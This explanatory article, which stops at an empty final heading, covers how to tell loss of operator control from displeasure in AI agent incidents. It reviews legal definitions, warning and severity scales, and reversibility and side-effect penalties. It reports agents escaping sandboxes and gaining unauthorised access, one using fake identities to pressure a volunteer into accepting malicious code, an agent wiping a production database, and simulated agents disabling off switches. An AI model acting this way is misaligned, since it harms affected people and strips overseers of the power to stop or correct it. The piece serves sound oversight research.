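# Telling loss of operator control from operator displeasure in AI agent incidents

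## What is the difference between losing control of an agent and being displeased with it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as deleting files or sending messages, over several steps towards a goal. Because an agent acts on its own, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it sometimes does things nobody wanted, and somebody then has to work out what kind of failure it was. People lose some or all control of an agent when they can no longer stop, challenge or undo what it does as they otherwise could have. They are displeased with it when they dislike what it did. Either can happen without the other, but they often happen together, and an angry message reads much the same whether people lost control or were only displeased.

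### The people involved, and what a review does

Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of documented failures, defines an agent as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and acts towards goals a user has set. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". That addition is awkward for a reviewer, who wants to find out whether anyone could oversee the agent and should not let the definition decide the answer.

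The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and is entitled to direct it. In a small deployment, the operator is also the user, the person who types the requests. In a larger one, they are separate. For example, a travel company runs a booking agent, and its customers use it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operator" more narrowly to mean those who access the model through Anthropic's programming interface, though they can also be users.

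An affected person is anyone who bears the effects of an agent's action. If the booking agent wrongly cancels a hotel's reservations, the hotelier is affected even though they have never used the agent and have no control for stopping it.

To reconstruct an incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows a method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes. The chain can include choices made in building the system, circumstances such as the tools available to the agent, and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or executing. Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, including each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

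This explains why something went wrong, but not what anyone lost. The tool records matter most for working that out. A transcript can show that the operator was furious, but investigators have to check the mailbox to learn whether the deleted messages can be recovered.

### Three powers: to intervene, to contest, to reverse

Intervening means limiting, pausing, redirecting or stopping an agent before or during an action. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car whose driver sees a group of preschoolers coming, pauses the manoeuvre until they have passed and then lets it resume. Because the driver has to see the children before intervening, Herrmann treats the ability to review as a precondition of control.

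A stop control must also handle actions already under way. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes direct control of the task. Both depend on how the system handles steps that are in progress or just completed. For example, a payment sent just before the user pauses the agent may still go through.

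Contesting an action means challenging it or its result before someone who has the power to change it. For example, when a library charges a reader for a lost book, she shows the receipt for its return, and the librarian cancels the charge. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) say that to contest a decision, a person needs enough information to demand that it be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which concerns the next decision. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview has recourse, but she does not yet have evidence that the rejection was wrong.

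*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a test of whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, obtain a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an intelligible explanation and remedy. A complaints address that nobody reads fails this test because it lets people express displeasure without giving them any power to contest the decision.

Reversing an action means restoring the earlier state, or one that is as good for the person concerned. Someone who deletes the wrong document can reverse the deletion by dragging the file out of the recycle bin, because deleting it only moved it there. As Wang and colleagues point out, reversal depends on what an action left intact, so a designer cannot simply add an undo button afterwards.

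Wang and colleagues describe bounding an agent, stopping it and reversing its action as one capacity at three moments. Bounding and stopping are both ways of intervening. Contesting should be treated separately because it is often the only power affected people have. The hotelier can't pause the booking agent or edit its database, but can ring the travel company and demand the reservations back. Strength in one power can also partly make up for weakness in another. A slow stop control matters less when every step is easy to undo, and requiring approval beforehand reduces the risk from steps that can't be undone.

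A reduction of control is a change that leaves a person with fewer or weaker means to intervene in, contest or reverse what an agent does than they would otherwise have had. It can be far smaller than the "loss of control" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

It is also narrower than some philosophical accounts. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue, with some justification, that writers on the subject rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, an agent that keeps botching its operator's work has reduced the operator's control, because the goals go unmet. A reviewer who adopted it would struggle to distinguish loss of control from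 disappointment. Other parts of their account are still useful here. Control comes in degrees, it always belongs to somebody in particular, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it, for example through a clumsy deletion.

The phrase "would otherwise have had" covers too much if read literally. An operator who tells an agent to shred old invoices has fewer options afterwards, so on that reading the agent has reduced the operator's control. Hardly anyone would want to count that, since the operator gave an instruction and got the intended result. A case is worth counting only if the person never chose to give the option up, and deciding what someone chose can take judgement.

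### Four things that one incident report can contain

Displeasure is a person's expressed annoyance, surprise or disagreement, however much control they still have over the agent. In a log, it appears as a correction, an objection or an interruption.

Overreach is an action beyond what the operator authorised. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, operationalises this by counting any action addressed to a resource outside a sanctioned set as an out-of-scope attempt, regardless of intent. The operator or the environment fixes that set. Bouke separately records attempts that a barrier blocked and attempts that took effect. For example, an agent that tries to open a locked payroll folder and is refused has gone beyond its authority but changed nothing.

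Realised harm is the documented damage from an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, records it only where a real party suffered a real consequence. A researcher's proof that an attack would work against a live product does not qualify.

Reduction of control completes the list. Some invented cases show how far the four come apart.

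- **Displeasure alone.** A charity asks its agent to draft a newsletter. The draft is dull, and the manager types "this is awful, start again". The agent stayed within its task, nothing went out, and the manager can edit, discard or stop as before.
- **Overreach alone.** An agent with instructions to tidy one shared folder also renames the files in the folder next to it. The log lists every change and one click restores the old names. The operator looks, finds the new names rather better and keeps them.
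- **Realised harm alone.** An agent with permission to spend up to £60 on a train ticket buys one for £55 when an equally good one cost £40. The ticket is fully refundable until departure. The traveller notices, decides that £15 is not worth the bother and travels.
- **Reduction of control alone.** A small firm asks its agent to free disk space by whatever means it finds suitable. The agent shortens the period for which the system keeps backups from thirty days to one. No file is missing and nobody complains, because nobody knows. But if someone spoils the accounts on Monday and discovers it on Thursday, the firm can no longer go back.

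A process that relies on complaints will miss the backup case. The same kind of loss can also fall on people other than the operator. Suppose a landlord's agent, told to simplify a website, removes the form tenants use to dispute charges. The landlord loses no control and may be delighted, but all the tenants, including those with no dispute this month, have lost a way to contest charges.

The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach gives a reason to count losing an option as a real loss even if nobody was using it. The approach judges how people fare partly by what they are really free to do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the one who fasts could eat. The traveller with the refundable ticket resembles the person who fasts, being £15 poorer by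 choice. The same article describes how people in harsh circumstances stop wanting what they cannot expect to get, so their own reports are an incomplete guide to their situation.

There is some evidence that users' satisfaction and control can differ in practice. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students. On five-point scales, satisfaction averaged 4.22 and sense of control 3.33, with only a moderate correlation between them (0.32). The survey measured felt control over chatbots rather than agents, so it cannot show how much control users actually had. It does suggest that satisfaction is a poor proxy even for the feeling of control.

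Displeasure is still useful evidence. An operator who types "stop" five times gives a reviewer a strong reason to check whether the stop worked. Vivid incidents often combine all four elements: an agent strays outside its task, deletes customer records and their backups, loses the business a week's orders and enrages its owner. Someone who learned about agents mainly from such cases could easily mistake the owner's anger for a measure of how much control was lost. An ignored instruction is harder to classify, since people disagree over whether disobedience by itself weakens the operator's ability to intervene.

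### Coding schemes, agreement and what a mixed count conceals

To compare many incidents, reviewers label each one using a coding scheme, a written set of categories and rules for applying them. A careful scheme takes a lot of work to develop. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team read 200 randomly chosen incidents, described what had broken down in each and grouped the descriptions into candidate categories. The team then revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds and ended with twelve kinds of failure, several of which could apply to one incident. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, so they used separate labels for having no time to stop an agent and for trying to stop it and failing.

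Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent coders give the same label. Raw percentages flatter the coders when a label is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 reports and each marks 10 as reductions of control. They coincide on 5 of those and both leave 85 unmarked, so they agree on 90 reports. Yet two people scattering 10 marks each at random would agree on about 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

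$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The invented coders score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 for their twelve categories, based on 139 incidents that two of them coded independently. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa. Their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels while checking every record, so the two judgements were not independent.

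A coding scheme is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and high agreement between coders does not make it valid. For example, if coders must record "loss of control" whenever a user objects, two coders may agree almost perfectly while counting objections instead of losses of control.

The label "loss of control" is easily stretched. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, notes that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. Suppose a tally lists 200 "loss of control" incidents, of which 150 are complaints about poor work, 35 are overreach that the operator could easily undo, and 15 are reductions of control, in which people lost the power to act. A reader who assumes that all 200 are reductions of control overestimates the problem more than thirteenfold. If the agents write better the following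 year, complaints might fall to 80 while overreach stays at 35 and reductions of control rise to 30. The total would fall to 145, which would look like an improvement even though reductions of control had doubled.

Real catalogues can have a similar distortion. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 38% of records involve realised harm. But harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in use and failures without an attacker, and in only 5 of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The 38% mostly reflects how many records of each type the collectors found, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as the risk of deploying an agent.

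Using separate labels cannot add incidents that were never catalogued, such as the one at the firm with one day of backups. Of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues coded, 152 involved an error that went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people, and that count includes only errors that somebody eventually found and made public.

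## How do official definitions and reporting rules describe loss of control?

Governments and safety researchers use "loss of control" for very different events. Some definitions apply as soon as an AI system disobeys, while others depend on what people can still do about it. The main reporting laws generally apply only after someone has been harmed.

Two invented incidents at a small museum show why the wording of a definition matters. In one, the museum's agent writes exhibit labels in American spelling, although the curator told it to use British spelling. She can correct the labels, and the agent stops whenever she tells it to. In the other, she asks the agent to delete duplicate photographs, and it also deletes the only backup of the museum's catalogue. Nobody notices because the working copy is fine, but if that copy fails, the museum can't restore it. Only the loss of the backup reduces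 the museum's control, so a definition of loss of control should cover the second incident and exclude the first.

### Disobedience or lost powers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines loss of control by how the system behaves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition, which lists alternatives including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. The last item on the bill's list mentions harm to humanity, but on a natural reading that condition doesn't apply to the others. American spelling would then count as loss of control, just as a disabled off switch would. The backup deletion would count too, because it went beyond the curator's request, and the permanent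 loss of the file would make no difference.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, focuses instead on what people can do. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this hard to apply. One misspelt label is weak evidence of lost control, but if the agent ignores the spelling rule every week, the curator arguably can't direct it reliably. After the backup deletion, she can still direct the agent and shut it down as well as before, but she has lost a way to recover her catalogue. Read literally, the code could therefore cover the repeated misspellings but not the backup deletion.

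Stix and colleagues argue against reading the code's definition so broadly, because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their reading is reasonable, but it excludes both museum incidents because neither is big enough.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, comes closer to a test of control. It defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert undesired and unintended outcomes. This definition covers intervention (preventing and constraining) and reversal, but it omits contesting and affected people other than the operator.

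The spelling clearly falls outside this definition. The deleted backup is harder to classify, because being unable to "prevent, constrain, or revert" ordinarily means being unable to do any of the three, and the curator can still stop the agent from deleting anything else. It is also unclear what the operator must be able to revert, since the paper's summary refers to outcomes, while its introduction refers to returning the system to a previous safe state. The summary's wording is more useful for reviewing incidents, because the museum could restore last week's version of the agent in a minute and still have no backup.

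The condition about authorised constraints also misses the case of the small firm whose agent cut its backups to one day, because that agent stayed within its authority.

### The IST's warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They choose seven indicators, which are behaviours that would be worrying if they occurred, and then look for documented cases. The indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. The warning levels depend largely on where and how often these appear:

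- **Level 0:** no documented cases in research, testing or real use.
- **Level 1:** cases only in research or controlled evaluations.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in production, meaning real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** a consistent pattern across several production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
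- **Level 4:** widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Systems that operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms also belong here.
- **Level 5:** fundamentally compromised control mechanisms, corrective measures that don't work and harm at scale, or a system that has pursued misaligned goals on its own with cascading effects.

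The definition is based on what the operator can do, but most of the levels are based on how the system behaves, so an agent could reach Level 2 or 3 while its operator can still stop it and repair any damage it caused.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applies the levels to three disclosures from that summer. In the first, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the second, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the open internet, leading to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. During one of these incidents, a software package ran on fifteen computers whose owners were not involved in the test. In the third, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in its own tests had invented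 online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer saw what was happening and refused.

The IST put these incidents at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments into production systems and all the cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. But the IST also found deception and manipulation in the British case, which brings that case to three indicators, and its schema requires only two in the same system or context for Level 3. The IST doesn't explain why it didn't assign Level 3. Level 4 is easier to rule out if its first four conditions must all be met, since the British institute found no resulting harm.

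Whichever level is right, a reviewer can learn little from it about who lost control. A Level 2 rating covers both the volunteer, who kept the power to reject the code and used it, and the owners of the fifteen computers, who had no chance to refuse the package before it ran. The reviewer would still have to find out what each person could do.

### Grades based on cost

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grade loss of control by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is as severe and permanent as an event can be.

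To find the boundaries, the team reviewed 130 works and identified 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to price. They used economic impact to estimate both criteria and converted it to a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5\times10^{14})}$$

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at about 62, or $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and the team adjusted that threshold for inflation to get $1.4 billion. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were graded Bounded, four Strict and none Deviation.

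If rebuilding the catalogue cost the museum $20,000, the loss would score about 29. Both museum incidents are therefore Deviations, which Stix and colleagues do not regard as loss of control. They give the same grade to an incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing.

Persistence covers only the difficulty of stopping further harm, so it doesn't distinguish the backup from the spelling. Stix and colleagues compare this to halting a row of dominoes as it falls, without standing the fallen ones back up. A deletion that takes one second therefore has almost no persistence, even if nobody can recover the file. They also used the same dollar estimate for both criteria, because persistence was hard to price separately. As a result, their graph can't show a loss that is permanent but has a small dollar value.

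Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover small events because none of the 12 scenarios describes one. This is weak evidence, since the scenarios come from a literature largely about future AI threats, whose writers had little reason to describe a museum's missing backup. The team also worries, more persuasively, that officials may stop listening if they hear "loss of control" every time an agent makes an expensive mistake. The grades help with that problem, and the team acknowledges that some contained incidents may be early warnings of worse ones. But how much an event harms a country doesn't determine whether an operator lost a power.

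### Control that weakens before anything fails

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes a method that engineers in safety-critical industries use to describe trouble that hasn't yet caused damage, and applies it to systems that contain AI. In this method, a controller, such as a human supervisor, sends commands to a process and receives information about its state. The controller must keep the system within its safety constraints, and has lost control if the system leaves them.

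The method defines a loss as a harm, damage or cost that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, and a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. The museum without a backup is in a hazardous state because one disk failure could destroy its catalogue. If the museum requires a recoverable copy at all times, the agent has caused the system to violate a safety constraint, and the incident counts before any loss occurs.

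The spelling rule doesn't normally protect anything that important, but some style rules do. A hospital may require staff to write "0.5 mg" rather than ".5 mg", because a nurse who misses the decimal point could give ten times the dose. An agent that ignores that rule creates a hazard. Barrett and colleagues' approach therefore depends on what a rule protects, whether or not it is called a style rule.

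They also describe how control can decay without a dramatic event. Staff become complacent after a long run without accidents, or their understanding of a system goes out of date as it changes. Weaknesses build up until something exposes several at once. Regular audits and reviews of changes can find these weaknesses earlier, such as a missing backup that nobody would otherwise notice.

The approach depends on someone having set the right constraints. A museum that never thought about backups has no rule about them for the agent to break, and Barrett and colleagues list missing constraints among the causes of lost control. The approach can also count too many incidents as loss of control. A system that briefly goes outside its limits and returns when the operator clicks a button has technically been out of control, even though the operator's powers worked perfectly.

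### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident:

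- Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, if this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The law defines such risks by the prospect of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
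- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

The law does not define "loss of control", so whether an incident falls in the third category depends mostly on whether it caused death or injury. Only the deception category requires no harm, and it protects the developer's control rather than that of an operator such as the museum, so neither museum incident would qualify.

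The EU AI Act also defines incidents mainly by their consequences. Under Article 3, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The rights category requires no physical or financial damage, so it might cover an agent that removed a legally required way to contest a decision. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, and these also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

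In the infrastructure category, reversibility applies only to a disruption that has already happened. Suppose an agent at a water company deletes the only backup of the pump settings. The company can no longer recover the settings if they are lost, and a warning would be most useful at this point, but water still flows, so there is no disruption to report. The incident might become reportable only three weeks later, when a fault erases the working settings and a town loses its supply because the engineers have nothing to restore.

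### Why California waits for harm

Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that OpenAI's breach that summer "did not meet the threshold" under the state's law. The breach fell outside three of the law's four categories because it caused no injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the outcome partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but this overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth category, deception.

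Legislators chose this narrow scope late in the process. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members of the Assembly, records an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". It describes the bill as very light-touch but gives no reason for the change. A year later, the Office of Emergency Services came closest to explaining it on the regulator's side, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

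Requiring harm before an incident must be reported has some merit, because an injury is usually easier to establish than a weakened ability to intervene, and a state office that received a report of every disobedient agent could miss the serious ones. But according to the law's findings, reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a rule that requires harm will miss many emerging ones. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries needn't describe each time a model escaped control.

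OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article also notes that similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger SB 53 either. The choice of trigger matters outside California too because, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The paper argues that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

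## How do reversibility and side-effect measures express what an action took away?

Reversibility and side-effect measures quantify the difference between what someone can still bring about after an action and what they could have brought about otherwise. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, developed the best-known ones in the late 2010s. They wanted a general penalty for damage because designers can't list everything a robot shouldn't break. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no incentive to walk around a vase.

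These measures could help with reviewing incidents because they count lost options, so the score doesn't depend on whether the operator complains. Deleting a museum's only backup should get a worse score than using American spelling on its labels. But the measures were meant for training agents, and a reviewer who uses one has to decide whose options to count and what to compare them with.

### Reachability and relative reachability

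A state is a description of the situation, such as which files exist. An action moves the world from one state to another, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the present state has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and an unreachable state has 0. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over chance, so if the only way back is a restore command that works half the time and otherwise ruins the backup, the reachability is 0.45. The maximum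 means that the formula assumes the best possible policy.

A simple measure scores an action by how hard it is to get back to the baseline, the state chosen for comparison. The score is 1 minus the baseline's reachability from the new state. The measure's weakness is that it gives every irreversible change the maximum score of 1, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent that had to push a box out of its way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Even the sideways push made the exact starting state unreachable, because after pushing the box back, the agent would be standing on the other side of it. Both pushes got the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter path and trapped the box.

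Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state after the action, $s'$ is the baseline and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. If a state has become easier to reach, the formula counts zero rather than a negative loss, so gains can't cancel losses. The agent took the longer path under this penalty because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable than a box in the open.

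### Four states of a museum's catalogue

Suppose the museum's catalogue and its backup can each either exist or not. Deleting either one takes one step, as does restoring the catalogue from the backup or making a new backup from the catalogue. If both are gone, there is no way back. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the reachabilities and the scores against baseline A are:

| Present state | Reach A | Reach B | Reach D | Reach C | Score against A |
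|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both exist | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B: catalogue deleted | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.0475 |
| D: backup deleted | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0475 |
| C: both deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

We score B by comparing its row with the row for A. The museum was in A and is now one step away from it, a loss of 0.1. Getting to D used to take one step and now takes two, because someone would have to restore the catalogue before deleting the backup, a loss of 0.09. States B and C are closer than before, but the formula doesn't count gains. The average loss over the four states is (0.1 + 0.09) / 4, or 0.0475. For C, the losses are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.70 over the four states.

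D also scores 0.0475, so losing the backup gets the same score as losing a catalogue that has a backup. The measure therefore does not reflect the loss of a safeguard. If a disk fault then destroys the catalogue, a museum with a backup moves only from A to B, while a museum without one moves from D to C.

The formula misses this for two reasons. First, losing everything is now one step away instead of two, which the formula ignores because it counts as a gain in the reachability of C. Second, the formula assumes the best policy, under which someone makes a new backup straight away. The curator won't do that because she doesn't know the old one is gone. If a reviewer leaves out the copying step for that reason, D scores 0.475.

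Obvious changes to the formula don't solve this. If it counts gains as well as losses, B and D both score 0.095. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most. The museum presumably prefers having only the catalogue (D) to having only the backup (B), so with those weights losing the backup scores lower than losing the catalogue.

The score also depends on the order of events. Deleting the catalogue scores 0.0475 while the backup exists, but 0.6775 against D once the backup is gone, about fourteen times as much for the same command. A reviewer who scored each step separately would attribute nearly all the damage to deleting the catalogue, although the earlier deletion of the backup made that damage permanent.

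### Whose reachability?

Suppose the agent deletes the catalogue and only the museum's IT contractor can restore it. The curator can no longer get from B to A or D, so her losses are 1 and 0.9 and her score is 0.475. This is ten times the earlier figure of 0.0475, which is still the contractor's score, although the physical state is the same. Reviewers therefore need to specify whose reachability they are measuring and, if they report that a deletion "was reversible", who could reverse it.

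If the curator relies on a contractor to restore the catalogue, her score falls in between. It is about 0.19 if the contractor always restores the catalogue when she asks and the whole process takes five steps. It rises towards 0.475 as the contractor becomes slower or less reliable.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call relative reachability and similar measures "indexical" because they measure what the agent itself can attain. This makes sense for training a robot but can mislead a reviewer. Suppose an agent changes all the museum's passwords and keeps the new ones. The agent can still reach every state it could reach before, so its score is zero, even though the curator is locked out.

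Whether an action can be reversed depends on skill as well as access. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function to increase over time, so that it increases most across changes that seldom reverse. They point out that observations of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, could teach the function that broken vases tend to become whole. They therefore used observations of an agent acting at random. Incident records can have the same bias. If one skilled administrator has always recovered a firm's lost files, deletion will look harmless in its logs, even for colleagues who couldn't have recovered anything.

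### Goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals. A reward function $R_i$ represents each goal, and $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect for that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

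$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent's task reward then falls in proportion to the penalty. The designers don't have to know which goals matter, because very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, as few as five randomly generated goals led an agent to avoid side effects that nobody had described to it.

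The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. Counting gains matters when someone tries to switch the agent off. A robot that hides from the staff can go on pursuing its goals, so hiding increases what it can attain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a simulation where the agent could disable its own off switch. When they compared its actions with never having acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone.

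Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making improvements. For example, an agent might get a penalty for setting up a useful second backup for the museum.

A reviewer can avoid this trade-off by measuring the operator's abilities instead of the agent's. Turner and colleagues' formula contains only the agent's abilities, so they have to penalise gains to catch an agent that escapes shutdown. For the operator, a disabled off switch is a loss, since she could stop the agent before and now she can't.

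### Three baselines and how each one fails

The **starting-state baseline** compares the world after the action with the world when the agent began, so changes that other people made count against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. If museum volunteers deleted two hundred outdated records during the week the agent was running, a review using this baseline would count those deletions against the agent.

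The **inaction** baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another simulation, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from breaking at the end of a belt. With some versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing.

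Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Naiff and Goel note that it isn't always bad, because a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Undoing an old change is riskier, since people may have made decisions that rely on that change.

A reviewer who uses the inaction baseline can also miss a loss. Suppose a scheduled purge would have deleted both copies of the catalogue at midnight, and the agent deletes them at noon. The agent's action scores zero, because the museum would have ended up in C either way. But the curator has lost twelve hours in which she could have cancelled the purge.

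The **stepwise inaction** baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. It penalises each change only once, so the agent has no reason to offset it later. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its weakness with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats looks no worse than the baseline. An agent moving the museum's catalogue to a new server could create the same situation by erasing the old copy before the new one is complete. Doing nothing at that point would lose the catalogue, so even a careless next step looks like an improvement.

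Comparing one step at a time can also miss delayed effects. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and it gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, disabling the switch now is worth 10. Doing nothing now is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only 1, although staying on is worth 10 more than being shut down. In their experiments, the version of the agent that compared single steps disabled the switch.

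The remedy is an "inaction rollout", which projects both situations forward with the agent doing nothing more and compares the results. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. The projection has to run long enough for delayed harm to appear. For the firm whose agent cut its backup retention to one day, a projection that ended before anyone needed an older backup would have shown no harm.

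### Whether an authorised person can still stop an effect

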